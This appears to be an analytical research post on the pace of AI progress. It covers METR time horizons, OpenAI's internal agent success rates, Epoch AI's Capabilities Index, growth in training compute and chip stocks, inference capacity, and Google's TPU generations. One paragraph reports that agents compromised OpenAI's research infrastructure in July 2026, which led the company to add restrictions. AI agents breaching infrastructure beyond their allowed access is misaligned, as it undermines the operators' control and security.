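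An agent can be at fault when it fails an unclear task, because working out what to do is part of research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a direct test, in which researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers and six days, computing power and thousands of dollars of model use to answer them. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents dropped promising directions on the basis of poor or synthetic data, gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The test can't establish a success rate, because it covered only two cases and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, but it shows failures of judgement that clearer instructions would not have prevented. Owen (2026) also answers no in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based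 on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

Naam credits METR with working on the gap between benchmarks and messy work, including in a report published the same day as his essay. He doesn't name the report, but METR's November update on public models fits the description. Its weaker results on work that calls for judgement support Naam's view of the level of AI capability, while the rapid gains elsewhere are consistent with fast growth.

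### Whether real-world ability is growing more slowly

Naam's second claim, which matters more for doubling times, is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew "dramatically more slowly" from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend predicts. He concludes that the gap is widening.

Four months is a very short period for such a conclusion. A horizon that doubled every 4.3 months would grow 1.9x in that time. If the first estimate were 20% too high and the last 20% too low, the measured growth would be 1.27x and the apparent doubling time would be nearly a year. If the errors were reversed, the apparent doubling time would be under three months. The 80% horizons calculated above can move by more than 20% when a single success rate changes by two percentage points.

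The tasks also changed. METR gives every model the same suite, whereas OpenAI's researchers decide each month what to delegate, and OpenAI warns that this may have affected its results. In an extreme case, agents would always succeed at 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of jobs writing code for running models, and researchers would at first delegate only the coding, then a mixture with 39% monitoring. Overall success would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's September report does list monitoring among the uses that had grown notably since January. Watching a training run for four hours may also involve a lot of waiting, so its length is a poor guide to its difficulty.

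Other changes would lower a model's measured success rate even if the model had improved. Researchers have increasingly delegated higher-level work, and a task can become harder without moving into a longer time group. They also run far more agents than before. In October the agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per calendar day, up from 0.5 earlier in the year, and over two-thirds of researchers ran at least four at once. Someone with many agents can risk giving some of them tasks that will probably fail.

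The summer of 2026 was also an unusual time to measure research at OpenAI. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training and restored it with many more restrictions. In August it confined work on its Astra model to more secure environments. These controls may have made some jobs, such as launching training runs, harder for agents, but OpenAI has not said how they affected success rates.

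No outsider has an independent count to check these figures against. OpenAI has reason to look advanced to investors and customers, which makes its low success rates more believable, but it also has reason to reassure a public worried about AI that improves itself. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic because, he says, the company has not released comparably detailed figures. His argument about growth therefore rests on one company, and changes in that company's tasks bias the figures in an unknown direction.

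### What would remain true of the pace

If Naam is right that the tasks AI can complete in real work are about 33 times shorter than those on METR's benchmark, the benchmark's doubling times still hold, because a constant gap doesn't change the growth rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 131 days per doubling, ability on real work would lag the benchmark by about 22 months. Forecasts that AI will complete year-long projects in 2027 would be too early by at least that much, if they refer to real research.

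An error in converting index points into hours of work would also not affect claims that compare the rate of progress in one period of an index with the rate in an earlier one. For example, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's assessment of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast since October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The error would, however, affect what the faster progress is worth in practice.

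A slower growth rate would change the outlook far more than a lower starting level. Going from 16 minutes to a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) takes a little over nine doublings. That would take just over three years at the benchmark's doubling time of 131 days, and just under four at the five months calculated for the 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon doubled only every 18 months, as the much weaker calculation above suggests, it would take about 14 years.

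## Epoch's Capabilities Index and the faster progress since 2024

METR's suite ran out of hard tasks in the spring of 2026, and OpenAI's figures on real work cover only a few months. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is better for detecting a change in the growth rate, because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones.

### How the index compares models that took different tests

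A score of 60% means little unless one knows how hard the test is, and the best evidence of that is how other models did on it. The ECI estimates ability and difficulty together. Epoch AI compares the idea to chess, where players and puzzles can both have ratings. Each model gets one number for its ability. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty and a slope that describes how quickly scores rise with ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects them:

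expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. METR's curve has the same form if C is the logarithm of a model's time horizon and D is the logarithm of a task's length. But METR measures a task's difficulty by timing people, while Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' results.

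Suppose there are two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, both with a slope of 0.1, and three models. Only model B has taken both tests.

| Model (illustrative) | Score on Easy | Score on Hard | Calculated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested | 130 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 150 |
| C | not tested | 73% | 170 |

The scale needs a starting point, so let A's ability be 130. A scored 50% on Easy, so Easy's difficulty is also 130. B's 88% on Easy corresponds to an ability 20 points above that, or 150. B scored 27% on Hard, which corresponds to an ability 10 points below the benchmark's difficulty, so Hard's difficulty is 160. C's 73% on Hard corresponds to an ability 10 points above that, or 170. We can compare A and C even though they never took the same test, because B took both.

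The answer depends on the slopes. If Hard had a slope of 0.2, the same scores would put B 5 points below Hard's difficulty and C 5 points above it, so C's ability would be 160. Testing A on Hard would help determine the slope, because A should score about 5% if the slope is 0.1 and less than 1% if it is 0.2. The real data has hundreds of scores with many such overlaps, and Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once.

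Real benchmarks have very different slopes. WeirdML, a coding benchmark, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4. But going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, that is two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI. The same underlying improvement would therefore look sudden on ARC-AGI and slow on WeirdML.

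The calculation uses no release dates or training compute figures, so an upward trend in the index cannot come simply from an assumption that newer or larger models are better.

The scores of the best models are uncertain, for much the same reason that METR's longest horizons are. On Easy, a model with an ability of 170 should score 98.2% and one with 180 should score 99.3%, so a few faulty questions could hide a 10-point difference. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, describes a trade-off in which questions of similar difficulty separate models well over a narrow range, while questions of varied difficulty cover a wider range with more noise. Epoch AI includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Even so, in its September 2026 data, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. At 14 points a year, that range covers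 more than five months of progress.

Old scores also change when Epoch AI recalculates the index with new results. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in one edition and 153.1 in a later one. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the institute switched the index to a Bayesian method on 4 November 2026, mainly to estimate uncertainty better. Scores from before and after that date may therefore differ slightly for reasons unrelated to the models.

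### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* examines 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a record. In the best fit with two connected straight lines, the index rises 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. The second rate is 1.85 times the first, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration.

At five ECI points per doubling of METR's time horizon, 8.3 points a year corresponds to a doubling every 7.2 months, and 15.5 points a year to one every 3.9 months. These are close to METR's own figures of seven and about four months. The agreement is reassuring but only partly independent evidence, because the five-point conversion came from comparing the two measures.

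The size and date of the change are much less certain than the fact that there was one. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3x to 3.1x, and the interval for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. When Epoch AI drew new samples from the data, two lines scored better than a single line in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra line.

The starting point also affects the size of the acceleration. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and by the end of February 2024 the record was only 0.3 points higher. A baseline that begins with GPT-4 includes this nearly flat year but leaves out the large step up to GPT-4, so it makes earlier progress look slower and the later acceleration look greater. Epoch AI's September 2026 update begins with GPT-4 and gives 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 for reasoning models, which is about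 2.3 times as fast.

April 2024 seems too early for reasoning models to be the cause, since OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, that September. The early date may result from requiring the two trend lines to meet. The September 2026 update does not require this, and its reasoning line starts nearly 5 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in February 2024. A method that forces them to meet would tend to put the change several months before the first reasoning model, even if progress only sped up once that model came out.

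### How Epoch AI tested for an acceleration

A curve that bends can always fit past data at least as well as a straight line, so a good fit is weak evidence of acceleration. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI therefore tested which curve best predicted scores that had not been used to fit it. For the ECI, it fitted each candidate to the data up to June 2024 and measured the error in its predictions for the following six months. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and measuring the error again, until it had used all the data.

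One of the eight candidates was a single straight line, another was a line that could bend once, and a third used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The other five were smoothly accelerating curves, ranging from one that steepens very gradually to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

Epoch AI applied them to four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
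- an index of several mathematics benchmarks
- an index made from WeirdML V2

The choice of data points could also create a false acceleration. For example, if companies start to release models more often, the later years have more data points and so carry more weight. Epoch AI therefore ran the test on four versions of the data: every model that set a record on release; the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; the best score available on each day; and the record scores with straight lines filling the gaps between them. The main conclusions held in all four.

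On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best, but several of the smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. The test is therefore good evidence that progress became faster, but it cannot distinguish a single change to a steeper line from growth that keeps accelerating. The forecasts from these two possibilities are very different, because the ECI gains about 14 points every year on a steeper line but gains more each year than the last on an accelerating curve.

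WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its data best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL training has not concentrated on. If that explains the result, the acceleration on other measures is partly specific to the kinds of work that companies have trained models to do. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could easily have gone undetected.

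The agreement of the other three is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they measure many of the same models, mostly on programming and mathematics, and so are not independent. Epoch AI also chose its candidates after reasoning models had arrived and done well, and predicting unseen scores does not fully remove that advantage of hindsight.

### Whether the gain was temporary

Even if reasoning models caused the faster progress, the new rate may not last. Companies began scaling up RL from a very low base, so the first increases added little to the total computing power used for training. If pretraining takes 100 units of computing power and RL takes 1, multiplying RL by ten raises the total from 101 to 110, an increase of 9%. A second tenfold increase raises the total to 200, an increase of 82%, and a third raises it to 1,100, or 5.5 times as much. After that, RL can grow only about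 as fast as the company's whole training budget.

Much of the growth that was possible while RL used little compute may have been over by the middle of 2025. According to notes in Epoch AI's data, RL used about 10% as much compute as pretraining for OpenAI's o3, released in April of that year, and between 10% and 100% as much for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. At 10%, one more tenfold increase makes RL compute equal to pretraining compute.

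Longer reasoning raises a similar problem. At first, letting a model think ten times as long may add only a little to the cost of an answer. The next tenfold increase adds ten times as much, and customers pay it every time they use the model. Better training makes each step of reasoning more useful, but thinking time cannot keep multiplying at the same rate for ever.

Alternatively, most of the gains from RL may be still to come. Companies may have spent heavily on RL while using poor environments, the sets of tasks and scoring programs in which a model practises. Good environments could then bring another sudden jump. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks a jump well above the trend is unlikely because companies have been improving their environments all along, so the measured trend already includes some of the benefit.

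AI's help with research is a poor explanation for the change in 2024. In the METR data that Epoch AI used, the best model in April 2024 had a 50% time horizon of less than nine minutes on software tasks. Such a model could save researchers a little time, but it could hardly have doubled the pace of the field. Even in spring 2026, Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI's help was speeding up overall progress by only about 1.2x.

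*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* presents the method behind the ECI as a way to detect the rapid progress that might follow if AI automated AI research. But the ECI's slope roughly doubled in 2024 without such automation, so a later acceleration could come from a new training method or a large increase in computing power just as well as from automated research.

### What public models show in 2026

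A single jump from reasoning models cannot explain the index's rise since September 2024. After such a jump, the index would have returned to its old rate of 6 points a year, going from about 137 in September 2024 to about 148 in June 2026. The actual record that month was 162.5.

A temporary period of faster growth is harder to rule out. If the faster growth is temporary, it should slow towards 6 points a year once RL takes up a large share of training. One way to check for a slowdown is to fit a line to the nine reasoning models that set records up to December 2025 and extend it into 2026. The table compares this line, which rises 13 points a year, with the scores in Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026.

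| Record-setting model | Release | ECI score | Line from 2024–25 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 160.7 |

The first of the four models is on the line and the others are slightly above it. The largest difference, 2.7 points, is about the size of the uncertainty in a single score, so these results do not show a second acceleration. The faster pace did last for at least 21 months after the first reasoning models, including most of a year after RL stopped being a negligible part of training. Either RL continued to yield large gains as it used more compute, or other improvements took over, but the ECI cannot show which.

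No model beat Claude Fable 5 on the index in the twelve weeks to 1 September. A pause of that length is not unusual, since o1's record from December 2024 stood for fifteen weeks. By mid-November, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index, according to Epoch AI. When Epoch AI gave them real tasks from its own work, neither met its standard for an employee.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Epoch AI's September trend line, extended to that date, predicts a record ECI score of about 168, with a 90% interval from roughly 165 to 174. OpenAI's internal version of the index also shows no slowdown. In the spring, Todd found that Claude Mythos Preview was well ahead of trend on Anthropic's version, the AECI, but roughly on trend on the public ECI.

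A slowdown would take months to become visible. If the growth rate fell from 14 points a year to the old rate of 6, the record would be about 4 points below the line after six months. The lower edge of Epoch AI's interval is a little less than 4 points below the line, so for roughly the first five months the slowdown would look like ordinary variation between models.

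## Growth in training compute and in the world's stock of AI chips

Computing power is the easiest driver of AI progress to measure, and its best-known doubling time predates the first large language models. In 2018, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing about 11.5x a year and 300,000-fold in total.

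Training compute did not keep doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI's series ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system with an exceptionally large training run for its time, and later models fell below the trend line. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, which collects Epoch AI's growth rates, gives 4x to 5x a year since 2010. From 2018 to 2025, doubling every 3.4 months would have multiplied training compute by 27 million, while growth of 5x a year would have multiplied it by 78,000. Extending the 2018 trend would therefore have overestimated 2025 compute about 350-fold.

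A new model can use less training compute than the one before it, even while the largest runs grow steadily. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. OpenAI had put most of GPT-4.5's compute into pretraining a very large model. It then found that reinforcement learning (RL) gave more improvement for the same money, and RL is cheaper on a smaller model because each practice attempt costs less to run. Since RL still used little compute, OpenAI could increase it greatly on a smaller model and still use less compute in total. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary, because RL would soon become a large expense too.

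The largest training run Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the record had kept growing 5x a year, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. Outsiders can't check this, because there are no public estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026. Applying the 5x rate after mid-2025 is therefore an assumption.

### Chips sold and chips in use

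Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x, or a doubling every seven months. It infers sales from revenue figures, other financial disclosures and analysts' reports, and converts each chip into H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip from 2022. Nvidia's older A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100, Google's TPU v5e as 0.2 and Nvidia's B300 as 2.5. To calculate the growth rate, Epoch AI fits a straight line to the logarithm of the quarterly totals.

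The method counts chips sold, including those not yet installed in a data centre. It also does not subtract chips that wear out, but this matters little while growth is this fast. If the stock triples every year, only a ninth of it is more than two years old. Data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin in 2024, but Epoch AI thinks these companies accounted for less than 10% of production at that point.

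A newer analysis, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026), finds that quarterly sales of computing power have grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5x a year. In 2023 they grew roughly 6x, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The seven-month doubling time covers both periods, so nine months is a better guide to the present. Epoch AI also sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its next generation, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

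Both rates describe new chips, although people often quote them for the world's whole stock. The stock is the sum of past sales, so its growth slows some time after sales growth does. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while new installations were 2.7x those of 2024. Together, these figures give a rough estimate of the stock's growth in 2024. The table sets the stock at the end of 2024 to 100 and assumes that new installations grow 2.5x a year from 2026.

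| Year | Newly installed | Stock at year's end | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | 26 | |
| 2024 | 74 | 100 | 3.9x |
| 2025 | 200 | 300 | 3.0x |
| 2026 (assumed) | 500 | 800 | 2.7x |
| 2027 (assumed) | 1,250 | 2,050 | 2.6x |

The stock's growth keeps falling towards 2.5x in the last two years, even though installations grow at a constant rate. Part of any slowdown in 2026 and 2027 will therefore be a delayed effect of the surge in installations in 2023, rather than evidence of new problems in chip supply.

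In January 2026 the world's stock of AI chips exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents, as The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If each H100-equivalent did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, the whole stock could have repeated Grok 4's training in about a day. A company that spread the same training over 100 days would need about 1% of the stock. Training runs can therefore grow faster than the stock for some years, if each uses a larger share of it.

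### More chips or better chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) finds that the computing power of leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5x a year between 2019 and 2025, doubling every nine months. The number of chips in these systems and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6x a year. Systems with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, and xAI's Colossus later had 200,000.

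Epoch AI's sales data for Nvidia show large swings from year to year, which an even split over six years can hide. The table sums the estimates for all Nvidia AI chips in the third quarter of each year.

| Third quarter | Chips sold | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 221,000 | 74,000 | 0.33 |
| 2023 | 400,000 | 343,000 | 0.86 |
| 2024 | 1,066,000 | 832,000 | 0.78 |

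From 2022 to 2023, Nvidia's customers moved from the A100 to the H100, and the average chip became 2.6 times as powerful while the number of chips grew 1.8x. Over the next year, with no new generation, the number of chips grew 2.7x and the average chip became slightly weaker because Nvidia sold many H20s, a slower model for China. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold 541,000 B300s, part of its new Blackwell generation, with the computing power of 1.37 million H100s. The B300s alone provided 1.6 times the computing power of everything Nvidia sold a year earlier, with half as many chips.

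New chip generations arrive only in some years, and in the years between, buyers have so far made up much of the difference with larger orders. A new generation therefore doesn't simply add to the usual growth. Sales of Google's TPUs recently rose because of both larger orders and more powerful chips. Somala and You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (2026), estimate that Broadcom, which supplies the chips to Google, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips are also more powerful. That is far faster than the industry's trend, but one quarter at the start of a product's sales is too little data to estimate a doubling time.

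### How many agents the chips can serve

Peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how many AI agents a chip can run. To produce each token, the chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and a cache of stored results from the text so far. Requests that run together can share the weights, but each needs its own cache, and an agent in the middle of a long job has a very large one. The chip may therefore spend more time reading data than doing arithmetic.

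Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as the usual arithmetic speed (Li, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, 2026). It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at the same time. Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache, and the model processes about 1,000 new ones (iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026).

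A simplified calculation shows why the result differs so much from peak speed. Suppose a model's weights take up 500 gigabytes (GB), each request's cache takes up 10 GB, and each request must receive 30 tokens a second. Each older chip has 140 GB of memory and can read 5,000 GB a second, while each newer one has 280 GB and can read 8,000 GB a second. Memory size limits how many caches fit alongside the weights, and reading speed limits how many caches the chips can read 30 times a second. The lower limit determines how many requests the chips can serve at once.

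| Setup (illustrative) | Requests per chip |
|---|---|
| 8 older chips joined together | 8 |
| 72 older chips joined together | 13 |
| 72 newer chips joined together | 26 |
| 72 newer chips, with numbers stored in half the space | 52 |

Eight older chips have 1,120 GB between them. The weights take 500, which leaves room for 62 caches, or about eight per chip. With 72 chips in one fast network, the weights still take up 500 GB in total, so each chip has more room for caches. Larger and faster memory doubles the number again, and so does a more compact number format. The newer setup serves over six times as many requests per chip, and none of the gain comes from faster arithmetic. (The calculation ignores delays in the network, which would reduce the benefit of joining so many chips.)

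Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell-generation chip, serves 8 times as many requests as the previous generation's H200. It is only 2.5 times as powerful when measured in H100-equivalents. Moving from the GB300 to the Rubin generation's VR200 should bring a further 2.2x gain.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) compares all AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold by the second quarter of 2026.

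| Measure of the stock | Growth in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to serve agents | 4.6x (4.2x–5.1x) | 5.5 months |
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic | 2.6x | 8.7 months |

Blackwell accounts for most of the difference. By mid-2026, it made up 50% of the stock's peak arithmetic and about 73% of the stock's capacity to serve agents. Google's TPU v7 made up about 14% of that capacity. Per unit of peak arithmetic, Blackwell chips could serve 2.7 times as many agents as the rest of the stock.

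The stock's agent capacity probably won't keep doubling every 5.5 months. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the stock's 4.6x growth. If sales kept growing at 3.3x, the stock's growth would fall towards that rate, a doubling every seven months. Sales growth could also slow, because the step from H200 to GB300 was unusually large and the next one is smaller. Much of the 4.6x looks like a one-time gain that fell within the year measured.

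The index describes what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, an open model, the GB300 reached about half of the calculated throughput. If every chip falls short by half, the growth rate is unaffected. If only Blackwell chips fall short, because their software is newer, growth was slower than 4.6x but faster than 2.9x, which is what it would have been if the mid-2025 stock had contained no Blackwell chips.

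Comparisons between two chips depend even more on the conditions. In NVIDIA's AgentPerf benchmark, a GB300 serves 57.5 agents at once and an H200 only 1.4, a ratio of 41. NVIDIA has an interest in reporting a large ratio, but a fair test could also produce one. If the model in the calculation above took up 1,000 GB instead of 500, it would nearly fill the memory of the eight older chips. They would have room for only 12 caches, or 1.5 per chip, while the newest setup would still serve about 52 per chip. The newest setup's advantage would rise from under 7 times to about 35. A ratio like 41 depends heavily on how well the H200 runs one model at one speed, so it would be a mistake to use it as a growth rate.

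### Money, power and memory chips

To keep up the present growth, companies would have to increase their spending about 1.7x each year, because they would need 2.5x as much new computing power and a dollar buys 1.49x as much as the year before. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cites a forecast of $600 billion for that year's capital spending by Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft. The forecast came from his guest, Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Three more years of 1.7x growth would bring that spending to about $2.9 trillion.

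However, some of the money for the next few years' growth is already committed. Dwarkesh Patel notes that $600 billion would rent nearly 50 gigawatts (GW) of computing for a year, far more than anyone could switch on in 2026, so much of it presumably pays for later capacity. Customers also want more computing than they can get. Demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them (*Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI, 2026). Dylan Patel argues that an H100 is worth more now than three years ago, whereas an ageing chip would normally lose value if buyers could get enough new ones.

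Individual companies can outgrow the industry only for a while. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, partly because it tripled its data centre power each year. If a company with 10% of the world's stock of AI chips grew 4x a year while the stock grew 2.7x, it would own nearly half of the stock after four years. Its growth would then have to fall towards the industry's rate. This limit is some years away, because the leading companies still use well under half of the world's AI computing power. But it makes growth of 5x a year hard to sustain into the 2030s unless the supply of chips grows much faster.

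Heffernan thinks electricity may be the first thing to limit growth. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the power needs of leading supercomputers have doubled every year, and their hardware costs have grown 1.9x a year. One of the largest sites, run by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 GW of power capacity and cost $35 billion. After three more years at these rates, a comparable leading site would need about 9 GW and cost $240 billion.

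Electricity supply has not stopped the largest projects so far. According to Epoch AI, since mid-2024 the record for a single data centre's power capacity has doubled every 10 months (*AI data centers*), and the record for its computing power has doubled every seven. The difference between the two rates (1/7 − 1/10) implies that computing power per watt has doubled about every 23 months. More efficient chips therefore help, but most of the growth in computing power still needs new electricity.

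Dylan Patel names power as one of three bottlenecks, along with logic chips and memory, but he expects the United States to solve it. He expects the main limit by 2030 to be ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest circuits on chips. Many suppliers can provide power plants and gas turbines, but every advanced chip factory depends on ASML's machines, so ASML could plausibly limit growth. Patel also expects an "enormous" shortage of memory chips. As the calculation for agents showed, a chip with too little memory can serve few long requests, however fast its arithmetic is. A memory shortage would therefore probably affect serving agents more than pretraining, where chips do much more arithmetic for each number they read.

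A temporary shortage of memory would only delay growth, but a lasting one would slow it. If memory production can grow only 1.5x a year and designers find no way to use less memory per chip, the supply of chips that need it can also grow only 1.5x a year, and its doubling time becomes 20 months.

### What slower growth would do to the time horizon

Slower growth in computing power would delay AI capability by an amount that depends on where better methods come from. Researchers find them by running experiments, which also need chips, so methods may improve more slowly too.

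The table compares two possibilities, using the illustrative rates given at the start (5x a year for training compute and 3x for methods) and METR's doubling time of 4.3 months since 2023. In both, training compute growth slows to 2.5x a year. The calculation assumes that the logarithm of the time horizon rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute. The last column shows the time needed to go from a horizon of 16 hours, METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, to a month of full-time work (167 hours).

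| Case (illustrative) | Doubling time of the horizon | From 16 hours to a month of work |
|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing 5x a year | 4.3 months | 15 months |
| Compute slows, methods keep their pace | 5.8 months | 20 months |
| Compute slows, methods slow in proportion | 7.6 months | 26 months |

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker argue for the last case in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute and methods, and investment in compute also produces better methods. Since compute and the horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive from the model that the horizon's growth rate must be proportional to that of compute. They then apply OpenAI's projection that its compute will grow more slowly than in the past. Under that projection, a one-month horizon at 80% reliability arrives seven years later than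 it would if the past trend simply continued.

The observation about constant rates is the weakest part of the argument. METR's time horizon trend has been steeper since 2023 than over the full series, while Epoch AI describes the growth of training compute since 2020 with a single rate. If the horizon sped up and compute did not, the two were not proportional in those years. GPT-5 also fits the model poorly, since OpenAI's horizon rose while its training compute fell. A defender of the model could reply that OpenAI's total computing power, including experiments, kept growing, and that the gain from the shift to RL will run out. A few years of data can't settle whether that reply is right.

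The model also assumes that AI cannot speed up the search for better methods while the supply of chips stays the same. AI agents that do research would weaken this assumption, because they could get more out of each experiment. The search would still depend on hardware, since agents run on the same chips as the experiments and may also take chips from training runs.

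## Google's TPU generations: what they change in training and serving

Google designs its own accelerators, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). It uses them to train and run its Gemini models, and it rents them to other companies, including Anthropic. Google publishes specifications for each generation, so anyone can check how much each new chip improves on the last and whether the gains are coming faster.

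A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Four bits can represent 16 values, eight bits 256 and sixteen bits 65,536. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less precise but lets the chip multiply more of them at once, so the table gives the number format with each speed. A petaflop is 10^15 operations a second. A superpod is the largest group of TPUs on one fast chip-to-chip network.

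| System | Announced | Peak speed per chip | Memory per chip | Chips per superpod | Open to cloud customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillium | 2024 | 0.92 petaflops (16-bit) | 32 GB | 256 | Yes |
| Ironwood | April 2025 | 4.6 petaflops (8-bit) | 192 GB | 9,216 | Since November 2025 |
| TPU 8t | April 2026 | 12.6 petaflops (4-bit) | 216 GB | 9,600 | Not by 14 November 2026 |
| TPU 8i | April 2026 | 10.1 petaflops (4-bit) | 288 GB | 1,152 (1,024 active) | Not by 14 November 2026 |
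| TPU 8tx | November 2026 | Same chip as TPU 8t | Not stated | Not stated | Not by 14 November 2026 |
| TPU 8i Max | November 2026 | About 20.2 petaflops (4-bit) per package | Not stated | Not stated | Not by 14 November 2026 |

*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives the specifications of TPU 8t, which Google built for training, and TPU 8i, which it built for serving. The Ironwood figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Google deploys new Axion CPUs and seventh-gen Ironwood TPU*. Trillium's speed comes from a sample report in a Google developer tutorial. That is a weak source, but the speed it gives is 4.7 times that of the older TPU v5e, the same ratio as on Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*. In mid-November that page still listed all four eighth-generation systems as "Coming soon".

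The two November systems contain no new chip. TPU 8tx pairs the 8t chip with different host processors and a different network, mainly so that governments and regulated companies can run models on confidential data, according to Kumari in *Google expands 8th Gen Tensor series with agents workload-focused AI chips*. TPU 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package. This doubles the speed of each package but not of each chip, so the gain is in how much computing fits in a rack.

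### How much of the gain comes from the number format

Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that a TPU 8t superpod has nearly three times the computing performance of an Ironwood superpod. He is comparing 121 exaflops with 42.5, a ratio of 2.8 (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops). But the 121 exaflops are for 4-bit arithmetic, as Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* notes, while Ironwood's 42.5 are for 8-bit.

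According to StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*, the same circuits do twice as many multiplications per cycle with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so halving TPU 8t's 4-bit speed gives its approximate 8-bit speed.

| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per superpod | 9,216 | 9,600 | 1.04x |
| 8-bit speed per chip | 4.6 petaflops | 6.3 petaflops (calculated) | 1.4x |
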